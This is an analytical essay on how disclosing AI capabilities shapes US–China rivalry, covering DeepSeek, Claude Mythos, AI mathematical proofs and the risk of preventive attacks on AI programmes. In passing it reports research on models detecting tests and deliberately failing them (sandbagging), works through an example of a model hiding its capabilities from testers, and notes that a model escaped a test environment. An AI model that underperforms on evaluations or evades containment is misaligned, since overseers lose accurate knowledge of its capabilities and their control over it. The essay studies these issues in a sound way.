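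The public record reveals even less about aims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* infers a drive for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the state's computing centres and research programmes. Some evidence also goes unread. In January 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, gave a full page to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. A partial English version, containing errors, appeared on a specialist blog a year later.

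### Why a test score is weak evidence

A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named for. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong, and cite Andrew Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks. Only 16% of them used statistical methods to compare models, so some published gaps between models could be due to chance. Scores can also be too high because the questions were in a model's training data, or because its developer tuned it to a popular test. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time.

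Models may also notice that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model did much better than chance, but not as well as the people in the study. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers could make a model deliberately fail tests of dangerous knowledge while answering other questions normally.

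Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack half the time, but fails deliberately whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests in five, testers will measure a success rate of 10%. A government that wanted its rivals to underestimate its capabilities could have a model trained to do this.

A display can also exaggerate a developer's capabilities, so how much it should change a rival's mind depends on how easily a weaker developer could have staged it. For example, an observer might think there is a 20% chance that a company has a model with some dangerous skill. A company with such a model would announce it 90% of the time, and a company without one would make a similar announcement 30% of the time to attract investors. After the announcement, the observer should raise the estimate to 43%. If a company without such a model could have managed the same display only 2% of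 the time, the estimate should rise to 92%.

Because the evidence is so imprecise, Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and warn that two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Blainey blamed most wars on this kind of mutual optimism, and AI capabilities are harder to count than ships.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

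In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The match had no military content, but Chinese officers took it seriously. Weeks later the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command.

*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania 2017) describes how the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, held high-level seminars on AlphaGo's match. Its strategists thought AlphaGo had proved that a machine could handle the kind of complex judgement commanders need, perhaps better than people. Some expected battle to become too fast for humans to follow.

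In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate how AlphaGo's match affected the PLA's writing on military AI. The method, synthetic control, combines series that the event did not affect into a comparison series that closely matched the affected one beforehand. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Xiao found that the PLA published significantly more on military AI after the match, and calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for China.

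The match also raised Chinese estimates of American strength. Xiao, as quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*, found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, although DeepMind was a private company that did most of its research in Britain. A company can therefore make a military disclosure unintentionally and without its government having any say.

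The match may not fully explain the rise in publications. In the same years the Pentagon was promoting AI and autonomous weapons under its Third Offset Strategy, which Chinese officers were also watching. Papers also cost less than weapons. China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, but Kania had described several national AI plans the month before. China reacted by investing, and Kania found ambition to overtake the United States and to use AI in war, rather than fear of an American attack.

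*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PLA still considers AI essential to its goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or exceed the American military by mid-century.

### DeepSeek and the American response

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best one OpenAI had on sale, and published its weights. A month earlier the company had reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this for the total cost, although DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

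After DeepSeek's release, American estimates of Chinese AI rose sharply, but Americans disagreed about what to do. Some argued that the chip restrictions had failed. Others answered that DeepSeek had trained on chips designed to comply with the first version of the rules, and that the government had since tightened the rules to cover those chips. They thought the release showed what China could do with a limited supply of chips, and saw that as a reason to limit the supply further.

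In April 2025 a House committee on competition with China called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and accused it of copying American models. In the same week Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The administration relented in July. These decisions came during a wider trade war, so DeepSeek was probably only part of the reason. DeepSeek's R1 model did not prompt the largest American spending announcement of January 2025, which was Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. They announced it on 21 January, before investors had reacted to R1.

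Because DeepSeek had published the weights, the Americans could check their first impression. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, reported that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The agency has a stake in the result, and its tests are as imperfect as any others. But it could run DeepSeek's models itself, which China's government cannot do with a closed American model.

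The tightening of April 2025 resembles a pattern Xiao identifies. Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to erode rather than when it is strongest, and explains the American chip controls this way. A display of capability by the rising state can hasten such sanctions by showing the other state that its leverage will not last. These sanctions have the same motive as preventive war but use economic pressure instead of force.

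*Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment published in June, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and called them a serious and growing threat to national security. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model said to rival some of the best American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then floated sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response.

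Displays can also change how a government sees itself. Chinese state media presented DeepSeek as proof of Chinese leadership, and Chinese military analysts praised its potential uses, according to Defense One (2025). *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles with China's view of its technological and economic position. If so, a successful release may make the disclosing state more confident while it alarms the rival.

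Talk of attacking rival AI projects came from outside government. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, writing as private citizens, proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement was closer to a weapons demonstration. The company said that its Mythos model had found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video, and had escaped from a closed test environment. Engineers without security training could ask it to look for flaws overnight and have a working attack the next morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to repair their software.

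A writer for the Chinese outlet GeekPark, translated by ChinaTalk, observed that Anthropic had told the world what its Mythos model could do while refusing to let the model do it. Anthropic showed that the capability existed without showing how it worked, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. But software flaws stop being useful to attackers once somebody repairs them, so the display also helped Mythos's potential targets, provided they used the repaired software.

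Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims about its model. ChinaTalk found few vocal doubters, even though Anthropic had a commercial reason to exaggerate. FFmpeg's code is public, so outsiders can inspect a fix to it, which may have made the claims more credible. Some commentators also saw calling a model "too strong to make public" as a sales strategy.

Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China expected the gap in security technology to widen, because Glasswing's members would learn of flaws that Chinese companies would have to find for themselves. China's banks, energy companies and hospitals use much of the same software. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, warned that if American companies stopped selling their best models, Chinese laboratories could no longer distil them and would struggle even to find out how those models solved problems.

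These were the views of analysts and journalists, while reports of the government's thinking come from unnamed sources. In August The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* carried a Bloomberg report that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and resented being denied access for normal purposes. According to the report, they were not preparing immediate action against American AI companies but were drafting responses, such as sanctions or a place on a restricted list, in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* notes that such penalties would do Anthropic little harm because it does not operate in China. It also reports that Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos in June.

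Both governments also moved towards talks. A week before President Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued that Mythos had made a government dialogue on AI risk urgent, and listed several other commentators who agreed. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert views, the summit began to build institutions for dealing with shared vulnerabilities, while the United States eased some controls on AI chips. The two governments have since announced that they will resume their official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection by researchers at Tsinghua University.

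Mythos was probably not the main cause, since the two governments had been easing tensions for six months before the summit. Bessent nevertheless said the two sides could have wholesome discussions because the United States was ahead, and he doubted they would be having them if China had the same lead. A government confident in its lead may find talks easy for this reason, but its rival has to decide whether the talks are a real negotiation or a way of managing it.

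By September relations had worsened again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI development, warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions on China. China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers in a magazine article that weekend, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

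The reported Chinese replies dealt with American motives and did not address Amodei's forecast of what AI would soon do. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Talks continued nonetheless. According to headlines published alongside 林's *黎曼猜想獲破？*, a Hong Kong report from November, the two governments agreed on AI guardrails around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human must take part in any military decision involving AI.

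### Proofs from models nobody outside can use

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how liquids and gases flow. The company had put millions of dollars of computing power into such problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. In October it published more than 700 further papers. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics.

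Results like these are much harder to fake than a test score. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. A rival can therefore verify the proof without trusting the company or knowing anything about the model. This display should move the observer in the earlier example to 92%. It also reveals that the company has something stronger than what it sells.

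The proofs are far less informative about military power. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the skill needed for such a proof does not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The comparison conveys the alarm well, but nobody knows what further work it would take to get from a proof to a weapon, whereas inspectors know what it takes to turn such uranium into a bomb.

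Cryptography is closer to military use, since governments protect their secrets with it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no government lost a source of intelligence when the attack was published. An agency that had broken a cipher its rival was using would have strong reason to keep that secret, so published attacks are a poor guide to how many ciphers a state can break.

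The reported Chinese reactions to the mathematical results come from academics, not officials. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields Medalist who directs a mathematics centre at Tsinghua University, said in October that a year earlier he had not thought AI's abilities so significant. UA.News' *Beijing creates mathematicians' alliance for AI research* reports that he now compares AI's advance in mathematics to a tsunami, and considers Chinese models good enough for ordinary users but well behind American ones in scientific research.

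Yau was speaking at the launch of an alliance of eight institutions and about 1,000 researchers that will build Chinese models for mathematics. According to City News Service's *Yau Mathematics and AI Lab Alliance Launched at Tsinghua University*, the alliance aims for scientific self-reliance, and the local government has promised full support. The launch came days after OpenAI's October release, too soon to be a response to it, but Yau pointed to the upheaval of the previous half-year.

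In November Yau Shing-tung helped found an Asian Mathematical Union and argued that AI gave Asian mathematicians a chance to "overtake on the curve" after decades of American dominance. The Standard's *Fields Medalist Yau Shing-tung launches Asian Mathematical Union* reports that the union plans to recruit 100 postdoctoral researchers a year, with 30 places reserved for six countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

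## Would disclosing AI capabilities make an attack on AI programmes less likely?

Governments have responded to displays of AI capability with spending, sanctions and talks. Some researchers have asked whether a government might go further and attack a rival's AI programme to hold it back. They disagree about how likely this is, and about whether a government would be less willing to attack if it could see more of the rival's programme.

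An attack on an AI programme need not look like the start of a war. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists chip factories, data centres, power supplies, researchers and the models themselves as possible targets, and missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination as possible means. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a saboteur who corrupted a training run might escape notice. Sabotage is still preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, and it could lead to war if the victim found out.

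### Is uncertainty the main danger?

Sarah Kreps thinks governments are most likely to blunder into conflict when they cannot tell what capabilities a rival has. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a state that tries to make itself safer can make others feel less safe. If they cannot tell whether its new weapons are defensive, they assume the worst and arm too, and may come to fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy. Kreps thinks AI makes this problem worse because outsiders cannot count code and datasets as they count missiles, and because companies with their own timetables do most of the development.

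She has a modest form of openness in mind. Developers would keep their designs and training data private, but foreign governments could see test results, the scale of training runs, and the electricity and computing power they use. Rivals could then adjust their expectations gradually instead of reacting to a shock. She would accept a faster race if progress were visible in this way, because it would shorten the period in which everybody is guessing.

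Her historical example is the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The missile gap complicates this example, because Khrushchev felt less safe once the Americans announced that they knew how weak he was, and the Cuban crisis followed a year later.

Kreps also expects advanced AI itself to reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and if rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. Mueller doubts that AI will help much in predicting decisions to go to war, since many factors affect them and there are few past cases to learn from. He adds that major wars usually result in large part from bad decisions by clever leaders who had fairly good information. In the same volume, James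 Fearon observes that nobody could test such forecasts against real data, so leaders would struggle to tell a good one from a misleading one.

Kreps acknowledges that openness may be hard to start. A state that shows its progress while its rival hides its own may lose ground, and a government counting on a temporary lead has the most reason to refuse. Miles Brundage, her main opponent in the volume, points out that outsiders can know how much computing power a country has without knowing how it uses that power, or even who controls it. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI companies got round American chip restrictions by flying suitcases of hard drives abroad.

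They also disagreed about timing. In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 make Brundage's forecast easier to believe. If he is right, the murky period will be brief whatever governments do, and rivals will have little time to get used to what they see.

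### Which beliefs would lead to an attack?

Mueller argues that an AI race can cause a conflict only if some leader wants to use force because of AI and then decides that the likely results are worth the risk. He says enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner weapons that others cannot defend against, a shield against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. The risk of attack depends less on whether AI can provide any of these than on whether leaders expect it to.

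A simple calculation shows how these expectations combine. Suppose that A fears B's AI programme. A expects to end up with nothing if the programme gives B a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that B could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Otherwise, A expects to keep half of what is at stake between them. An attack reduces A's payoff by 0.1, on a scale where everything at stake is worth 1, and has a 50% chance of stopping the programme for good.

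Let π be A's estimate of the chance that the programme, left alone, would give B a decisive advantage. Attacking saves A's half of the stakes only if the programme would have given B the advantage and the attack stops it, so the expected gain is 0.5 × π × 0.5. This exceeds the cost of 0.1 if π is above 40%.

Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not get a decisive advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10%, because even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a rival's nuclear forces. In this example, A would attack if it accepted Delaney's estimate but not if it accepted the reader's.

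The threshold also depends on A's other two estimates.

| Chance that an attack stops the programme | Cost of attacking | A attacks if it puts the chance of a decisive advantage above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.3 | never |

Disclosure can change the first column as well as the last. Mueller warns that sharing technology and developing it openly may make rivals less suspicious but will also tend to make them better able to attack. If openness showed A where the programme was vulnerable and raised the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 80%, it would have to bring π below 25% instead of 40% to keep A from attacking.

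Some disclosures help B on both counts. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple, and recommends removing obvious weak points. B could safely show that it has many data centres and spare copies of its models, as long as it did not reveal how to break into them. Better still, B could show that it would recover quickly, since an attack that only delays the programme is worth less to A.

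Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, apply them to three AGI scenarios, and conclude that the probability of war is low. They think a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A likely reason is that a state with AGI would see its value clearly and might have better tools for an attack, while a state that is behind would be guessing at the danger and might face a stronger enemy.

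If they are right, the state in second place should be more careful than the leader about what it reveals, because rivals alarmed by the leader's progress may be unable to do much about it. If the follower shows that it is about to catch up, the leader learns that its monopoly is ending and that there is still time to save it. The follower would be safer if it could hide its progress until it had caught up, much as China concealed its new missiles and later paraded them.

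China's leaders may not want to attack anyone's AI programme. Mueller suggests they might let the Americans win the race, steal the results and put them to better use, in which case sabotage would destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt Washington could control an AGI developed by a private company. Information that helps China keep up could then make an attack less attractive, which gives the United States a reason to tolerate some leaks.

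Mazarr also mentions the fear that a rival might lose control of its superintelligence, which could then threaten everyone. A government with this fear would want to know how well the rival's developers understood and controlled their systems. Learning that the rival had peaceful aims would not calm it, and evidence that a model was very capable could only make it more anxious.

### Would AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

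A nuclear-armed state that believes a rival's AI could leave it with nothing usually assumes that AI would make its nuclear weapons useless. Fearon argues that this is unlikely, because AI would have to let its owner either destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. Hacking the command systems might disable the weapons for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy them before the other side recovered.

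The defender could also make the attacker's task harder. It could use decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and choose launch plans by tossing coins in private, which no computer could predict. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small warheads into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defence.

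Economic growth would do little to weaken nuclear deterrence. The United States has a far larger economy than North Korea and thousands more nuclear warheads, yet it cannot safely overthrow North Korea's government. Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can win. He concludes that the fear of losing an AI race does not justify panic or a pre-emptive attack on a rival's programme.

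If Fearon is right, both π and the cost of attacking change in ways that favour peace. A nuclear-armed A would not expect to lose everything to a superintelligent B, and attacking a nuclear-armed B could cost far more than 0.1. But the facts that would reassure A are mostly about A's own submarines and warheads, which A knows more about than B does. B can add little except evidence that it is not using its AI to hunt for them, which would be hard to produce without revealing how its military uses AI.

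Fearon allows for some exceptions. AI might help a state seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, before the defender had adapted. If only one side could shut down its rival's military communications, it could gain a large advantage for a time. He also thinks that in a severe crisis, even small improvements in the chance of a disarming strike could make both sides more afraid that the other would go first. Publishing such an improvement during a crisis would be a bad idea because it could raise the risk of a pre-emptive attack.

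Fearon's argument is strongest about conquest. A ruling party may be more afraid of losing control of its own people than of losing territory, and nuclear weapons are a poor defence against propaganda. Fearon thinks it is fanciful that AI could persuade a huge majority of people of any view, and expects more division and distrust instead. But leaders who expect such manipulation could see a rival's AI as a threat to their survival.

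### Is the truth less frightening than the fear?

Delaney favours transparency because he thinks shared knowledge of AI capabilities probably makes war less likely. He adds that transparency could backfire if learning more about a rival's AI made a country more worried. He worries most that no other country could punish a state for breaking its promises if that state had a decisive advantage.

In the example, disclosure prevents an attack if A thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is 50% and learns that it is 10%, but causes one if A thinks the chance is 20% and learns that it is 60%. The earlier example of fast and slow risers works the same way. Kreps and Delaney are therefore arguing partly about whether governments now fear AI more than they would if they knew the truth.

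A developer cannot disclose whether its model would lead to a decisive advantage, because it does not know. It knows how the model performs on tests and what the model does inside the company, but the advantage depends on what later models can do, how quickly armies adopt them and how rivals respond. Neither side knows these things, so they are not private information that disclosure could reveal.

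Two governments can therefore draw different conclusions from the same demonstration. An impressive result in mathematics or coding raises A's estimate of π if A already thinks that such progress leads quickly to military power, but may barely change it if A thinks that the difficulty lies in factories, training and military organisation. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for a drone swarm, which would still need production lines and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests before it was useful.

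According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, AGI would cause strategic surprise only if its applications were both transparent and integrated into military capabilities. If so, displays of military AI would alarm rivals more than benchmark scores would. Another reader of Delaney's post expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its uses in hacking and military planning growing too gradually to cause a scare. A sudden disclosure could cause that scare by showing rivals all at once what they would otherwise have noticed over years.

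Mueller advises the leader of the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival is insecure. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, because companies and individuals who want investment have strong incentives to exaggerate. Companies also have more reason to tell investors about their best results than about failed projects. Rivals who hear mostly about successes may become more afraid than the company's own engineers think they should be.

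Disclosing limits would do more to calm a rival than disclosing successes, if the rival believed the disclosure. A government could publish how often its military AI failed in exercises, or how long it took to put a new tool into service. But the rival would have to consider whether the government was trying to lull it, and a government that also wants to deter attacks has reason to keep its failures secret. Released model weights are more convincing, though they show only the limits of the model the developer chose to release.

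### Openness to make sabotage a credible threat

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want rivals to see one another's programmes for a different reason. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, by means ranging from covertly damaging training runs to striking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that knows its bid for dominance would fail has little reason to try.

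The threat works only if rivals can see such a bid and reach the data centres behind it. They must also be able to tell it apart from ordinary commercial work, or they might sabotage the wrong project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to be more transparent with each other, and data centres to be built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In this argument, openness reassures a rival that it could stop the programme in time, but does not reduce its fear of a decisive advantage.

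Debs and Monteiro's model of arms programmes supports part of the case for disclosure, because in the model the threat of attack deters a state from arming if its rival can detect a large enough share of attempts. The required share rises as arming gets cheaper. AI programmes may be worth having even without a military advantage, because they earn money and speed up science. If a bid for dominance has no net cost, the threat deters it in the model only if the rival can detect every attempt.

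States could ease this problem by setting a high threshold for sabotage, so that each could keep the commercial benefits of AI. They would then need to recognise when an ordinary programme became a bid for dominance, but two data centres may look alike from outside even if one is training a better chatbot and the other a system meant to improve itself.

Mueller says deliberate vulnerability could reassure a rival, but thinks it would be hard to arrange in the United States. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, which would have to agree to stay exposed. He also notes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. If one side were easy to sabotage and the other were not, the threat of sabotage would restrain only the first.

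Threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter sabotage either. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If each side wrecked the other's best data centres, the state that was behind would lose less. The leading state would therefore have to threaten something worse, and might not be believed.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a bleaker conclusion. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to the model makes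 the competition worse.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary. In the RAND game, both sides sabotage each other. More information about capabilities would not help, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma already knows the payoffs. Disclosure could help only if it changed those payoffs, for example by showing that sabotage would fail or that the victim would know who had done it. The result also depends on a single round of sabotage being worthwhile, and Fearon's nuclear auction gives both governments a reason to think that it is not.

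### Preparing to detect and stop a breakthrough

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), written by the former White House official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. It recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. It also recommends that officials run an exercise on when and how they might halt a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal the technology or work out how to copy it if China develops AGI first.

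TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on how a state that was behind could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes called bombing and missile strikes the final option, with the greatest risk of escalation. The published recommendation is for an exercise, although the headline makes it sound like a proposal to bomb China.

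Stokes wants American agencies to work out in advance what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. Officials who had settled on a standard of proof beforehand might be less likely to act on a rumour. But a threshold could also commit them to action, because once the evidence reached it, an adviser who wanted to wait would have to explain why.

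CNAS itself gives reasons to think that such evidence would be hard to interpret. AGI might not arrive at a single moment, and outsiders might not be able to observe it. A country that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, which might sometimes be unworkable. The think tank also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community, though it is in Silicon Valley.

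If the arrival of AGI is hard to see, an American government watching for a Chinese breakthrough could easily be wrong. It might mistake a good commercial model for the start of a decisive lead, or miss a far more dangerous project. More disclosure by China would make both errors less likely, but it would also give the United States the information it needed to decide when and where to strike.

Chinese state media reacted as though the threat were serious. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stressed the think tank's links with the American government. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if a country could treat a rival's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids as a "strategic threat". It called for open international cooperation on AI but did not offer to show the Americans how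 advanced Chinese AI was. A government has good reason to keep its calls for cooperation general if it expects its disclosures to help a rival choose targets.

TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in wartime and disrupted American military systems. The attack showed that a state much weaker than the United States could reach such buildings, though it was not an attempt to stop Iran's enemies from developing advanced AI. Data centres are hard to hide, so a government would protect its AI programme better by spreading the work across several sites than by keeping their locations secret.

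RAND already runs exercises of the kind Stokes recommends. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an acute crisis on the way to a transformative AI future. Such exercises can show officials which facts they would want before deciding. They are less useful for predicting what a government would do, because the players don't face the consequences of their decisions.

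### Disclosure and corner-cutting

Even if nobody attacks, openness may affect how carefully developers work. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled what happens in a technology race when the competitors learn how capable they all are. Each competitor can give up speed for safety, which makes it less likely to cause a disaster if it wins but also less likely to win.

The answer depends on how close the race is. If disclosure shows that one competitor is well ahead, the leader can be careful and the other would gain little by cutting corners. If it shows that they are nearly level, each learns that taking slightly less care over safety could decide the race, and both take more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that openness lowers the risk of disaster overall, except when a small lead is decisive.

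A simplified race shows why this exception arises. Two developers each choose a level of safety from 0 to 1, and each one's score is its capability minus its safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%. Each developer values only a win without a disaster. They are equally capable half the time, and otherwise one of them is 0.5 ahead. Developers with equal scores are equally likely to win. A developer's chance of winning rises steadily with its lead in score, until the lead is large enough to guarantee victory.

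| Lead that guarantees victory | Risk if neither knows who is ahead | Risk if both know they are level | Risk if both know one is 0.5 ahead | Average risk if both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 66% | 73% |

When a developer needs a lead of 0.7 to be sure of winning, luck matters a good deal. Disclosure makes no difference to developers who are level, but it lets one that is ahead choose more safety, so the average risk falls slightly. When a lead of 0.2 is enough, disclosure raises the average risk from 60% to 73%. A developer that does not know where it stands has to consider that the race may already be decided, in which case cutting corners would achieve nothing. Disclosure removes this reason for caution when the developers are level.

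There is some evidence of corner-cutting. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He also notes that outside testers had a few days to a few weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas companies sometimes held models back for months in 2023. He attributes the change partly to better safety processes and partly to competition.

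This model measures the risk of an accident, not the risk of war, since the competitors cannot attack each other. A wide gap between rivals is the safest situation in the race because the leader can take its time, but it may be the most frightening one for a government that expects the leader to dominate it. Disclosing such a gap could therefore make developers more careful but also make a rival government more willing to attack.

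The risk of an accident can also motivate an attack. If a close race led both sides to cut back on safety, and each could see the other doing it, a government that feared an uncontrolled AI would have a reason to sabotage its rival's programme even if it did not fear the rival's intentions. Disclosing capabilities without disclosing safety measures would leave that government to assume the worst about the rival's safety.

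## What must accompany disclosure for it to reassure a rival?

Publishing safety measures might calm a government that fears an accident, but it would do little to reassure one that fears how its rival will use the technology. If China were sure that the United States would soon have AI able to overwhelm it, another demonstration of American capabilities would only confirm this. China would want a reason to believe that an American government with such power would leave it alone.

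In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could supply that reason. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They focus on the United States because it has several advantages in AI development, but they think other countries might need to make similar commitments.

### Why promises lose their value

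A promise of restraint has to hold even when the United States is far stronger than it is now. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Today the country keeps its word partly because it needs trade, allies and a good reputation. With a decisive strategic advantage it would need them less, and a penalty for breaking a promise that looks enormous now might be trivial if AI had made its economy many times larger.

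They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. In the usual models of signalling, a government is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. But governments lose elections, and a leader who means well now may think differently once domination is within reach. So China could believe everything the current president said and still fear the next one.

A government can make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest use Quek's division of such costs into four kinds, based on when the government bears them and whether it can avoid them through good behaviour.

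A government ties its hands when it makes a promise that would hurt it only if broken. Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before any first strike on a foreign state, so that a president who ignored it would face a political fight at home. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end within a day. American voters might also forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won.

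A sunk cost is one that the government pays at once, whatever it does later. For example, it could spend heavily on research into making AI models obey a published specification that tells them to respect other countries' sovereignty. If it also committed to funding that research every year, the later payments would be installment costs, which it would owe however it behaved. This spending would be a weak signal, since developers want obedient models anyway.

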